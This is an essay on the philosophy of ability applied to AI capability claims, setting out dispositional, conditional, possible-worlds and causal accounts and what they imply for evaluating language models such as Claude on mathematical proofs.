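# Ascribing capabilities to AI systems: dispositional accounts of ability and their limits

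## What it means to say that a system can do something

To ascribe a capability to an AI system is to claim that it can do something, such as write working code, translate a contract, or deceive a user. Developers publish such claims with each new model, and regulators want to know which are true. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such claims true of people. Some treat an ability as a disposition, a property like fragility that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. More recently, some philosophers have applied this idea to machine learning models. Others hold that beings who reason and choose have a different sort of power, which no list of dispositions captures.

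One example is the claim that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can prove theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for more than 160 years. Alpöge released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker the next day and declared "full confidence" in the result. The claim that Claude can prove theorems therefore seems safe, but a speaker can mean at least four things by it, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

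To say that Claude can do something may mean only that it has done it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, treats earlier results in *About FrontierMath* (2026) as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. One success is then enough, provided that it was the system's own. By Alpöge's account, as related in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof may therefore establish only that Alpöge can prove the Riemann hypothesis using Claude. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish such claims from claims about the model, since inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model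 that cannot create malware itself. It can also be unclear what counts as success. OpenAI released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the machine-checked proof did not match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported, though Hansen thinks the checked version probably does solve the problem.

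A weaker claim is that the system might produce a proof, meaning that a proof is among its possible outputs. A stronger claim is that it would produce one if asked, and there is much less evidence for this. Anthropic had reported in August 2026 that Claude, when asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, failed to resolve it but produced a different new result. (Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so the two reports may concern different models.) Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI systems more systematically in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 open problems from a catalogue of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each of five systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two (3%). By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's (2026) tally, people had solved 17 of the 68, with or without AI. That tally differs from the share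 that a given model solves in a single attempt, which announcements of successes rarely include. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that the company acknowledged failures on other major problems but did not disclose how many.

Requests can also make a model seem less capable than it is, because it may refuse to do something it could do. A system's propensity is how inclined it is to do something. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes propensity as what a system tends to do and capability as what it can do.

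Finally, a speaker may mean that Claude has a standing ability to prove theorems, which it keeps while nobody is using it and which explains its successes. Buyers and regulators usually want to know about this ability because, unlike a lucky success, it supports a forecast about the next problem. That forecast may not extend to other kinds of tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

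### Abilities, dispositions and causal powers

People use the word "ability" broadly, for whatever a thing has when it can do something. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, collects sentences about enzymes that are not able to digest fibrous proteins, a detector that will be able to detect the Higgs boson and a warmer atmosphere that is able to hold more moisture. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. In the taxonomy of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), only agents have abilities, and an ability relates an agent to an action, so speaking French is an ability but merely understanding it is not. The broad use suits the question better, because the narrow one would settle by definition whether an AI system has any abilities. A capability is then a general ability that people ascribe to an AI system, without assuming that the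 system is an agent. Harding and Sharadin also stay neutral on agency.

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks. In *Dispositions*, Mumford (1998) takes it as the general criterion for a disposition that its manifestation, the behaviour in which it shows itself, need not occur. Abilities, too, can exist without being exercised. A person sitting still keeps her ability to raise her arm, and a model that no one is running keeps whatever ability it has to write code.

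A causal power is a property that enables a thing to bring about a change or undergo one. A magnet has the power to attract a nail, and the nail has the power to move towards the magnet. These are equally good examples of dispositions, and Mumford notes that terms such as "causal power", "capacity" and "ability" can convey the same idea. Philosophers disagree about whether powers are basic features of the world or derive from something else, such as a thing's structure together with the regularities that things of that structure obey. This matters in practice for AI. If a capability is just a pattern in how a system would behave, we could learn everything about it from a complete enough set of tests. If it is a power that produces the pattern, then tests are evidence of something further, and examining the system's inner workings may provide evidence of it too.

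A capability is a property of the thing that has it. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper on how to classify such properties, gives the example of a student who has learned to program in C++ and could lose that capability only through some material change in her brain. People also say that someone "can" issue orders when they mean that she has the authority to, which she could gain or lose without any change in her at all. A company that forbids its chatbot to give medical advice changes what the chatbot "can" do in this sense of permission.

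Kittle borrows the example of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is bound to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. Ben can swim in the sense that he has the general ability to do that kind of thing, but he cannot in the sense that he lacks the specific ability to do it here and now. The philosopher J. L. Austin added that "can" sometimes conveys only opportunity, as when a bad player could have smashed the ball if he had been any good. A model that writes and tests programs is in much the same position as Ben when its operator has switched off the tool for running them.

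A general ability can still be fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tennis player who can serve only in very favorable conditions, on a well-kept court with hardly any wind. She has the general ability even when she is miles from a court, but she can exercise it in few places. Evaluators often find that language models' abilities are fragile in this way, with a model answering a question correctly but failing when it is reworded.

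Such cases are one reason cognitive scientists separate competence from performance, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work on grammar. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion, which distractions can affect. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a model's score often rises when the tester asks it to write out its intermediate steps or shows it a few worked examples, although the model is unchanged. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* uses the distinction to examine when a machine's odd failures reflect a deep difference from people and when they are superficial.

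Success can also be superficial. If Kevin had seen all the test vases before and memorised their labels, a perfect score would be evidence of his memory but not of an ability to spot forgeries. Millière (2026) surveys a dispute over whether language models succeed through human-like capacities or through shallow pattern matching. That dispute is partly about whether their success is superficial in this way, and higher scores alone will not settle it.

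If an evaluator can attribute every failure to poor test conditions, no test could ever show that a model lacks a capability, so someone has to specify which conditions count.

### "Can" as possibility

Linguists have an account of "can" that gives conditions a formal place. Kratzer (1977), in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean*, argued that both words are relative. A speaker who uses them has some body of facts or rules in mind, often without stating it, and "can" expresses compatibility with that body. Philosophers and linguists usually put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Let *f* be the set of background propositions. Then:

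"It can be that *p*" is true relative to *f* if and only if there is at least one possible world in which *p* and every proposition in *f* are true.

"Must" requires *p* to be true in every world that fits the background. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the background explicit with the phrase "in view of". For example, in view of the available evidence, John might have been the murderer if he did it in at least one world that fits the evidence.

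Suppose someone has stolen Jane's bicycle. Jane can ride a bicycle in view of her balance and training, but not if the theft is added to the background. The account thus covers general and specific ability with one meaning of "can" and two choices of *f*. It also explains how two people can disagree about a chatbot without either being wrong. One may mean that the chatbot can write a phishing email in view of its training, and the other that it cannot deliver one to the user in view of its developer's output filter.

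Not every linguist analyses "can" in terms of possible worlds. *Enablement and possibility*, a paper on "can" and "may", rejects possible worlds altogether and derives all uses of "can" from the idea of enabling.

Another worry is that an account of how people talk about abilities may not tell us what abilities are. Kratzer's account may be right about when people will accept an ability claim, but it seems odd that what Jane is able to do should depend on what the people discussing her happen to care about.

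The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised a more damaging objection in 1975, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in his life. Whatever happens is possible, so if ability is possibility, he was able to hit it. But he lacks the ability to hit the bull's-eye, as his next hundred throws will show. In logical notation, with ◇ for "it is possible that", the principle *A* → ◇*A* holds for possibility but not for ability.

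A defender can give this principle up, since some systems of modal logic do without it. Kenny's other example is harder to answer because it relies on a principle that holds even in the weakest of the standard modal logics, ◇(*A* ∨ *B*) → (◇*A* ∨ ◇*B*). Given a pack of cards, a person can pick out a card that is either red or black on request. Without seeing the faces, he cannot pick out a red card on request, or a black one. Suppose that being able to do something means doing it in at least one suitable world. Then there is a suitable world in which he picks a card that is red or black. If the card in that world is red, he is able to pick a red card, and if it is black, he is able to pick a black one. Both conclusions are false.

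Mark Brown replied in 1988 that an ability claim is about a set of possible worlds and requires success in all of them. There is a set in which the card player always draws red or black, but none in which he always draws red. This account still explains ability in terms of possible worlds, but it gives up the idea that success in one world is enough.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the same point with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each successive piece of text at random, with equal chances, from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 pieces and an answer takes 20 of them, the chance of any particular answer is one in 100,000²⁰, or one in 10¹⁰⁰, which is still greater than zero. So for any given question, there is a possible run in which UNIFORM answers correctly, and there is a possible run in which it prints a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.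 If bare possibility were enough for a capability, UNIFORM would be able to do everything that any language model can do. A capability therefore requires some degree of reliability. How much may depend on the case. Harding and Sharadin allow that for harmful behaviour, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which a model does it may be cause for concern.

### What a language model consists of

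Real language models are closer to UNIFORM than they may seem. At its core, a language model is a fixed mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The scores depend on the model's weights, a large collection of numbers that are set during training and ordinarily stay the same while people use the model. In symbols, the function *p*_θ, with weights θ, maps a list (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) to a vector *z* with one score for each token in the vocabulary.

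That function neither reads nor writes text. A tokenizer has to turn the user's words into tokens, and a sampling procedure has to turn scores into a choice. The usual first step is a formula called softmax, which gives token *i* the probability

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a positive number that the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it out. The procedure then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random, perhaps from a shortlist. The software adds the chosen token to the list and runs the function again.

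Softmax gives every token some chance because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely tokens, any language model could therefore produce any text in its vocabulary, up to its length limit. Models differ in how likely they are to give a good answer, and to which questions, so the mere possibility of a good answer cannot distinguish a capable model from an incapable one.

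Commercial products add much more. The developer may insert instructions before the user's first message, and the two together make up the prompt. Filters may screen inputs and outputs. Tools let the system search a database or run code it has written. The software that passes input to the model, connects the tools and acts on the output is called the scaffold, or harness. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and count everything else, including the tokenizer and sampling, as background conditions, which a tester holds fixed or varies around the model. They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention.

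What a capability claim means can depend on what we count as part of the system. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some theorem in one attempt out of a hundred. An engineer runs it 300 times and checks each attempt with Lean, which rejects the bad ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The model on a single attempt is little better than Kenny's darts player, but together with the loop and the checker it can prove that theorem fairly dependably.

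### Three questions about capability claims

It is an open question whether dispositions can ground capability claims at all. On a conditional analysis, a system can do something if it would succeed were it to try. This might exclude lucky successes, but it requires an account of what trying could be for a function that scores tokens.

An older doubt about treating abilities as dispositions comes from Aristotle, who held that powers involving reason differ in kind from other powers. A doctor can use knowledge of medicine to heal or to harm, whereas fire only heats. Some philosophers now speak of two-way powers, which an agent can exercise or not in the same circumstances. If they are right, a person's ability to lie differs in kind from a glass's fragility, and anyone who ascribes the ability to deceive to a chatbot has to say whether it is more like the person's ability or the glass's fragility.

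People also describe AI systems as deciding things for reasons. A decision process is reason-responsive if it recognises reasons and would decide differently if those reasons were different. It remains an open question whether this description is compatible with capability claims that assume no agent, or whether accepting one gives us reason to doubt the other.

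## Abilities as dispositions

The simplest way to tie an ability to behaviour is with a conditional statement. David Hume did this in 1748 when he described liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this passage as a forerunner of later theories. A prisoner in chains lacks liberty in this sense because he would stay where he is whatever he chose.

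### The conditional analysis

G. E. Moore gave the idea its modern form in 1912. One morning he had neither walked a mile in twenty minutes nor run two miles in five, yet he could have done the walk and could not have done the run. Moore suggested that "I could have" is often short for "I should have, if I had chosen". In general terms:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S chose to do A.

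This conditional analysis deals well with the cases that are problems for bare possibility. The hopeless darts player would probably miss the bull's-eye if he chose to aim at it, so his one lucky hit does not give him the ability. Kenny's card player would draw a card that is red or black if he chose to, but he might not draw a red one if he chose to. The analysis also appealed to compatibilists, who hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Even if a person's choice had causes going back centuries, it can still be true that he would have acted differently if he had chosen differently.

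Later philosophers mostly replaced "chose" with "tried". Kittle recounts that they did so because people do many things without first choosing to, and because choosing deliberately can disrupt a highly skilled movement. Trying seemed safer because most users of the revised analysis did not think of it as a separate event before the action. To try to open a jar is to do, on purpose, whatever one thinks opening it will take, and if the lid comes off, trying to open the jar and opening it were the same action.

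Austin argued against the conditional analysis in his 1956 lecture "Ifs and Cans", reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961). In his example, a golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. This can't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try and missed. So it seems that someone can have an ability even when the conditional "if they tried, they would succeed" is false.

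One reply is that the golfer keeps his general ability to sink short putts and lacked only the specific ability to sink this one. Austin had tried to block that reply by insisting that he meant conditions exactly as they were. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that the reply also has an unwelcome consequence. If you try to pick up a coin and it slips, the reply implies that you were unable to pick it up, and in general that nobody ever fails at something they are able to do there and then.

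Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection runs in the opposite direction, holding that the conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability. In his example, someone offers him a bowl of small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since nothing is wrong with his arm. But he cannot take one, because his aversion prevents him from choosing to.

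The obvious fix is to add that the person must also be able to choose, or to try. Kittle argues that this creates a much bigger problem for the "try" version than for the "choose" version. Choosing is a particular kind of act, so a defender of the "choose" version can analyse every ability except the ability to choose and admit that the account is incomplete. A defender of the "try" version can't do the same. If trying to do something just is acting, then asking whether Lehrer's man can try to take the sweet is asking what he is able to do, which the analysis was supposed to explain. Kittle concludes that trying-based versions are viciously circular.

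Kittle tests this on two attempts to say, without circularity, when a person is able to try. Roderick Chisholm's condition, proposed in 1967, is that nothing is already causing the person not to try. Kittle imagines Kasumi, who at one o'clock has a 0.01% chance of getting a call at 1:05 telling her she has won a car in a draw she does not know she entered. No call comes. Before 1:05 nothing has ruled out her claiming the car at 1:06, and she would succeed if she tried, but it was never in her power to do so. Chisholm's condition is therefore too weak. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan proposed in 2017 that some action must be "practically available" to the person, which roughly means that she could reasonably decide to do it. Kittle replies that a man who does not know he has a phobia of red sweets could reasonably decide to take one and then find himself unable to reach for it.

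The conditional analysis still has defenders, such as Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), who offer several versions of it for the ability to do otherwise. But most philosophers had given it up by the early 1970s. Its revival began with discoveries about dispositions, drawn from examples such as fragile glasses and live wires.

### Finks and masks

For a long time, philosophers explained dispositions with the same kind of conditional. On this account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The blow is the stimulus, and the breaking is the manifestation.

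C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the conditional analysis in 1994. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when something touches it. Suppose a safety device detects any approaching contact and cuts the current at once. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct if you touched it. A reversed device could turn on the current in a dead wire at the moment of contact, so that the conditional is true of a wire that lacks the disposition. Such a device, called a fink, removes or adds a disposition just when a test would have revealed whether it was there.

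David Lewis responded in 1997 with a more careful conditional. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property such that, if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept that property for long enough, the stimulus and the property would together cause the response. The wire with the safety device now counts as having the disposition, because we ask what it would do if it stayed live.

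Lewis's repair does not help with masks, which stop a disposition from showing without changing the disposition or its basis. Mark Johnston's 1992 example is a fragile glass with packing inside it, which survives being struck even though its structure is unchanged. Alexander Bird described similar cases as antidotes. A poison remains poisonous even when the person who swallows it has taken something that stops it from working. Other things mimic a disposition. A concrete block with a bomb attached may be sure to fly apart when hit, but nobody would call it fragile.

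Vetter and Jaster conclude from these cases that a disposition depends mainly on what the thing itself is like, while the truth of the conditional also depends on everything around it, including packing, bombs and safety devices. (Some dispositions do depend on other things, as a key's power to open a certain door depends on the lock.) Hardly anyone concluded that glasses are not fragile, but philosophers disagree about what to do next. Some look for a better conditional, others explain dispositions in another way, and Martin thought that no analysis was possible.

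### The new dispositionalism

If conditionals fail even for glasses, their failure for golfers may reveal nothing special about golfers. Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara each built on this thought in the 2000s, and their view has become known as the new dispositionalism. They kept the link between trying and doing but expressed it with a disposition instead of a conditional. In Fara's formula of 2008:

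S has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if S is disposed to do A when S tries to do A in C.

Vihvelin, Smith and Fara disagree about what a disposition is. Vihvelin and Smith think conditionals still have a role in explaining dispositions, and Vihvelin builds on Lewis's version, while Fara does not use conditionals. The proposal that abilities are dispositions does not depend on who is right. Whatever explains why the packed glass is still fragile should also explain why a gymnast on a rocking boat, or after several drinks, is still able to do a handstand.

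Treating abilities as dispositions should also help with Austin's golfer, who misses a short putt he is able to make. A disposition may occasionally fail to show even when nothing identifiable interferes, as long as it shows reliably enough across suitable occasions. The golfer sinks nearly all his short putts, so one miss does not count against his having the ability. This objection, one of the two classic ones, no longer looks serious.

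Like Moore, the new dispositionalists mainly wanted to defend free will. They argue that a person can have the ability to refuse a bribe even if it was settled long ago that she would take it, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if the past and the laws of nature guarantee that it will never get wet. Vihvelin concludes that human capacities differ from those of thermostats, cars and computers only in complexity. A thermostat has a simple disposition to switch the heating on when the room cools. On Vihvelin's account, a person who can choose for reasons has a large bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions in response to desires and beliefs, and to start reasoning about what to do when she wants to make a decision. If that is right, a computer could in principle have the abilities a person has, though it might lack many of the dispositions they require.

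The strongest case for the dispositional view is that it explains how abilities persist when unused, why one failure is weak evidence that an ability is missing, and why the word "ability" applies to both people and machines.

The phrase "in circumstances C" still needs to be explained. We can call the packing a mask only if we already think that fragility should be tested without it. *Abilities to do otherwise* (Kittle 2015) argues that the definition of a disposition or an ability must include the surrounding circumstances as well as a stimulus and a manifestation. Kittle later gave an example that makes it difficult to say that these circumstances are the normal ones. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Each of them can memorise a pack of cards, but no single set of conditions would let both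 show it, and there are no accepted normal conditions for this feat. People are also sometimes interested in unusual conditions. For example, a lieutenant who asks whether a bridge can hold a company marching in step wants to know about an unusual load.

Kittle thinks the speaker's intentions determine which circumstances are relevant. This need not make abilities depend on anyone's interests. Mary has the ability to memorise cards while listening to heavy metal whether or not anyone cares, and the speaker's intentions determine only whether the speaker is talking about that ability. But a claim such as "Mary can memorise a pack of cards" is then incomplete until someone specifies the conditions.

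### People who cannot try

Lehrer's objection is harder to answer. Vetter and Jaster press it with Peter van Inwagen's case of Betty, who is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. If she tried to raise it, she would, because she could only try if she were awake. Her arm and nerves are in good order, so she also seems to have a disposition to raise her arm when she tries. The new dispositionalists would then have to credit her with an ability she lacks.

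Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to a stimulus that cannot reach it. A rubber ball nailed to a wall so that nobody can drop it, he says, is no longer disposed to bounce when dropped. Likewise, Betty cannot try to raise her arm, so she has no disposition to raise it when she tries. Randolph Clarke objected in 2009 that this makes dispositions depend on the wrong things. Salt sealed in an unbreakable jar would stop being soluble, though the salt itself had not changed. Clarke's objection seems right, and Fara's reply is especially awkward for a view whose appeal comes from the example of the packed glass, because it would be odd if the glass kept its disposition to break when packed but lost it in a stronger box.

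Vihvelin's answer depends on how the coma works. If it has damaged whatever normally takes Betty from trying to moving, Betty has lost the disposition, and the theory gives the right result. If that mechanism is intact and the coma only stops her from trying, whether we can truly say that she is able to raise her arm depends on the context. Neurologists talking to each other may be right to say that she is able to raise it but unable to try. In most conversations we mean more by "able", including the ability to choose to raise it for reasons. Betty lacks some of the dispositions that make up that further ability, so in those conversations we can truly say that she is unable to raise her arm.

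Vetter and Jaster think this only moves the problem. The extra dispositions have their own stimuli, such as desires and beliefs, and the coma might block those too while leaving every mechanism in working order. They ask us to imagine that Betty's coma leaves her with no mental states at all, but that everything that would take her from one mental state to the next still works. There is a good sense in which she cannot add 279 and 315 in her head, although by stipulation she has all the relevant dispositions. Vetter and Jaster conclude that a disposition requires only a mechanism that would turn a given input into a certain output, while an ability, in at least one important sense, also requires that its owner be able to supply the input.

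Their argument is persuasive about Betty, but it is less clear what it shows about abilities in general. A pocket calculator switched off in a drawer is in much the same state as Betty, with its mechanism intact and no input, yet most people would say that it can add 279 and 315. People, unlike calculators, are expected to start their own sums. So the objection seems to work against the claim that the abilities of agents are dispositions, but not against the weaker claim that things which never start anything have abilities that are dispositions. It also casts doubt on Vihvelin's comparison with thermostats, because someone who thinks agents differ in kind from thermostats would point to the power to initiate.

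### Poets and sprinters

Vetter and Jaster also argue that some people have abilities without being disposed to exercise them when they try. A poet may be able to write great poems yet produce nothing in months of trying, until a line comes to her in the shower. Trying may even make it harder for her to write. Even if every intentional action involves trying, as some philosophers hold, and the poet was therefore trying when she wrote the poem down, her attempts fail far too often for her to count as disposed to produce great poems whenever she tries.

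Similarly, Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, the world record, yet he almost always failed when he tried to run that fast. Vetter and Jaster hold that a disposition must show itself fairly reliably under the right conditions, whereas we sometimes ascribe an ability after very few performances. Anthony Kenny thought that one performance might be enough to show that a man can push his wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope.

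Bolt's one race is excellent evidence about his muscles and training, while a single bull's-eye by Kenny's darts player proves nothing. The difference is presumably that anyone who throws enough darts will hit the bull's-eye eventually, while nobody has ever run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds by luck. A defender of dispositions can reply that Bolt was far more likely than anyone else to run such a time, and that there is no reason for every ability to require the same rate of success. Vetter and Jaster themselves allow that the reliability a disposition requires varies with context. Their objection therefore seems weaker here than in Betty's case, though it does show that "reliably" has no fixed meaning, so anyone testing an ability has to say how much success is enough and why.

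Another repair defines ability in terms of success instead of trying. Several philosophers of knowledge, including Ernest Sosa and John Greco, have treated abilities as dispositions to succeed, as Gilbert Ryle did earlier in his account of skill. In the form that Vetter and Jaster discuss, an ability to do A is a disposition to do A well whenever one does it. This fits the poet, who writes well when she writes, but it ascribes too much ability to Bolt. There is no unsuccessful way to run 100 metres in five seconds, so if he did it, he would do it successfully. The account therefore implies that he and everyone else can do it.

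Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defends a better version. Her "success view", simplified, is that a person has an ability to do something if and only if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The threshold can vary, which lets the view handle the Bolt case. To deal with blocked intentions, Jaster also requires at least one relevant situation in which the person intends to act. If Betty is in her coma in every relevant situation, she never intends to raise her arm and so lacks the ability, but if she is awake in some of them, she has it. Jaster's approach gets the cases right, but the results depend heavily on which situations count as "relevant". She also extends the view to abilities that don't involve intention, such as smelling and digesting.

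### What is up to the agent

Clarke raises another objection to the new dispositionalism. Suppose I have an unimpaired capacity to do something, but a fink or mask would stop me if I tried. Suppose also that it is not up to me whether the fink or mask is there, or whether it would stop me. Clarke argues that it is then not up to me whether I exercise the capacity, and that there is an ordinary sense in which I am unable to do the thing. Dispositions were attractive because they survive interference, but this also makes them unsuitable for saying what someone is free to do.

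The natural reply is that Clarke is talking about specific ability and the dispositionalists about general ability. This answers the complaint that dispositionalists have described something other than an ability, but it does little to support their defence of free will, because when we blame someone for failing to save a drowning child, we assume that he could have saved her then and there. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, uses a similar distinction between global and local abilities to argue that the dispositional defence of compatibilism is mistaken.

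Clarke's objection therefore succeeds against the ambitious use of the theory but does not threaten a modest one. According to the abstract of his paper on PhilArchive, Clarke accepts that one kind of capacity to act consists in having a disposition. Identifying that kind of capacity may be enough to establish what a system could do across many users and settings, but establishing what it can do now, with its present safeguards switched on, also requires looking at the masks.

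In *Are abilities dispositions?*, Vetter (2019) argues that neither the new dispositionalism nor the success-based view from the theory of knowledge works as a general account of abilities. This is probably right. Agents differ from fragile glasses in ways that affect some of what we say about what they can do. Yet the dispositional view can handle masks, occasional failures and varying standards of reliability. Its difficulties arise mainly in cases where a person cannot begin to act.

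### A state that is enough

Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* offers a rival account that explains ability in terms of causes rather than dispositions or agency. It starts from an oddity in how people use "can". Susie, a child who is bad at darts, says she can hit the bull's-eye on this throw. Her claim seems untrue, but if her mother answers, "No, you can't", that seems wrong too, because Susie might get lucky. It also sounds odd to say that someone with one ticket in a fair lottery is able to win, or that she is unable to.

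Santorio explains this with a presupposition, which must hold for a sentence to be either true or false. "Ben doesn't know that Clem won", for example, presupposes that Clem won. According to Santorio, "S can do A" presupposes that in every possibility under consideration where S does A, some state of S is causally sufficient for it, given the background circumstances. When that holds, the claim is true if S does A in at least one of those possibilities. Susie hits the bull's-eye in some possibilities but only by luck, so the presupposition fails, and what she and her mother said is neither true nor false.

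A small causal model shows what "sufficient" means. Let each of four variables be 1 if the thing in question obtains and 0 if it does not: *C* for favourable circumstances, *I* for the thrower's intention, *M* for a correct throwing movement and *T* for hitting the target. For Ava, an expert, Santorio writes

*M* = *I* and *T* = min(*C*, *M*).

If circumstances are favourable, *C* is 1. Setting *I* to 1 makes *M* equal to 1, so the smaller of *M* and *C* is 1 and the target is hit in every case that fits the equations. Ava's intention is therefore sufficient. For Ben, a beginner, the movement also depends on luck, which we could write as *M* = min(*I*, *L*), where *L* is 1 only when he is lucky. His intention is not sufficient, because *T* could still be 1 or 0 when *I* is 1.

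The account handles disjunctions as well. Clem always hits the dartboard but cannot control where. Her intention is sufficient for hitting the top or bottom half, but not for hitting either half in particular. The account also implies, plausibly, that Betty cannot raise her arm if we consider only possibilities in which she is still in her coma, because she raises it in none of them.

Santorio's account has a gap, though, because he does not say in general what counts as a relevant state. He thinks it is clear enough in his examples. But when Susie gets lucky, the exact speed and angle of her hand as the dart leaves it are also states of Susie, and in still air they are sufficient for hitting the bull's-eye. If those states count, the difference between luck and ability disappears. To keep the difference, we have to count her intention and leave out the details of her arm, which brings back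 something very like trying, at least for people.

Full sufficiency may also be too strict a requirement. Bolt's intention never guaranteed a time of 9.58 seconds, and random sampling means that a language model's weights and input don't guarantee a particular answer either. Santorio could treat the random draw as part of the background, or require only a state that makes success very probable. The second option would bring his account much closer to a dispositional one.

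### Things that do not try

Santorio wants an account of ability that does not rely on agency, because much ordinary talk of ability involves no agent. For example, steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons, and a certain type of coal is able to burn without producing smoke. A person can also have an ability that involves nothing she does on purpose, as when someone on medication is able to process sugar quickly. Vetter and Jaster note that a person who can read may read the advertisements she passes even while doing her best to ignore them.

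Besides the enzymes and the particle detector, Kittle's examples include the human visual system, which is able to work out the colour of an object in different kinds of light, and an asteroid that can cause a mass extinction on earth. None of these has a mind or tries to do anything. If "can" means the same in these sentences as it does when we talk about people, then no analysis that relies on trying can be complete.

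Moore had noticed this difficulty. Some ships can steam at 20 knots and others cannot, but a ship does not choose its speed. He suggested that perhaps we mean the ship would go that fast if the men on board chose. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan say much the same about an elevator that can carry three thousand pounds, which would go up with that load if its operator tried to send it. For a flower that can follow the sun, they suggest stretching the notion of trying to cover flowers. Kittle grants them this but points out that their account also requires following the sun to be practically available to the flower. They explain a practically available action as one that an agent could reasonably conclude in favour of, and flowers do not conclude anything. The asteroid is a harder case because its mass may make it able to cause an extinction, whether or not anyone could bring it down on us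 by trying.

"Can" and "able" have the same general and specific uses for machines as for people. An elevator under repair can carry three thousand pounds but is unable to carry anything today, much as a swimmer tied to a chair can swim but not now. This would be a strange coincidence if "can" were ambiguous, and enzymes and asteroids had abilities in a sense unrelated to the one that applies to swimmers. The new dispositionalists could accept that ambiguity, since Fara, for one, offered his account only for things that people do as a result of trying.

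A dispositional account can cover all of these cases if the stimulus can vary with the thing. For the elevator, the stimulus is a load and a press of the button; for the enzyme, it is contact with a protein; and for a swimmer, it is usually trying to swim. But this more general account gives us no way to choose the stimulus in an unfamiliar case, such as that of a language model. Most of what a model does follows a prompt, as the elevator's movement follows a press of the button. But rewording the prompt can change the outcome, and the model may refuse, so we cannot simply equate asking a model to do something with its trying to do it. Harding and Sharadin keep the word "try" and look for something in the model that could count as trying.

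## A conditional analysis of model capabilities

Harding and Sharadin, philosophers at Stanford and the University of Hong Kong, want a definition of capability that evaluators can use. They start with a deliberately crude test in which an evaluator gives a model one question under one set of conditions and concludes that the model has the ability if and only if it answers correctly. They use the flaws in this test to derive three requirements for a better account.

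### Luck, bad light and coincidence

The crude test gives full credit for a lucky guess. A better account would treat more reliable success as stronger evidence of an ability. Requiring reliability prevents us from crediting UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token at random, with abilities because of its lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, states this requirement numerically. By its definition, a task falls within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it reaches a threshold that separates stable capability from lucky guesses.

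An account should also distinguish competence from performance. Kevin, the expert on Ming vases, may fail to recognize one in a badly lit room and still be an expert. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that a failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the model having it. For example, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters, and its difficulty is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

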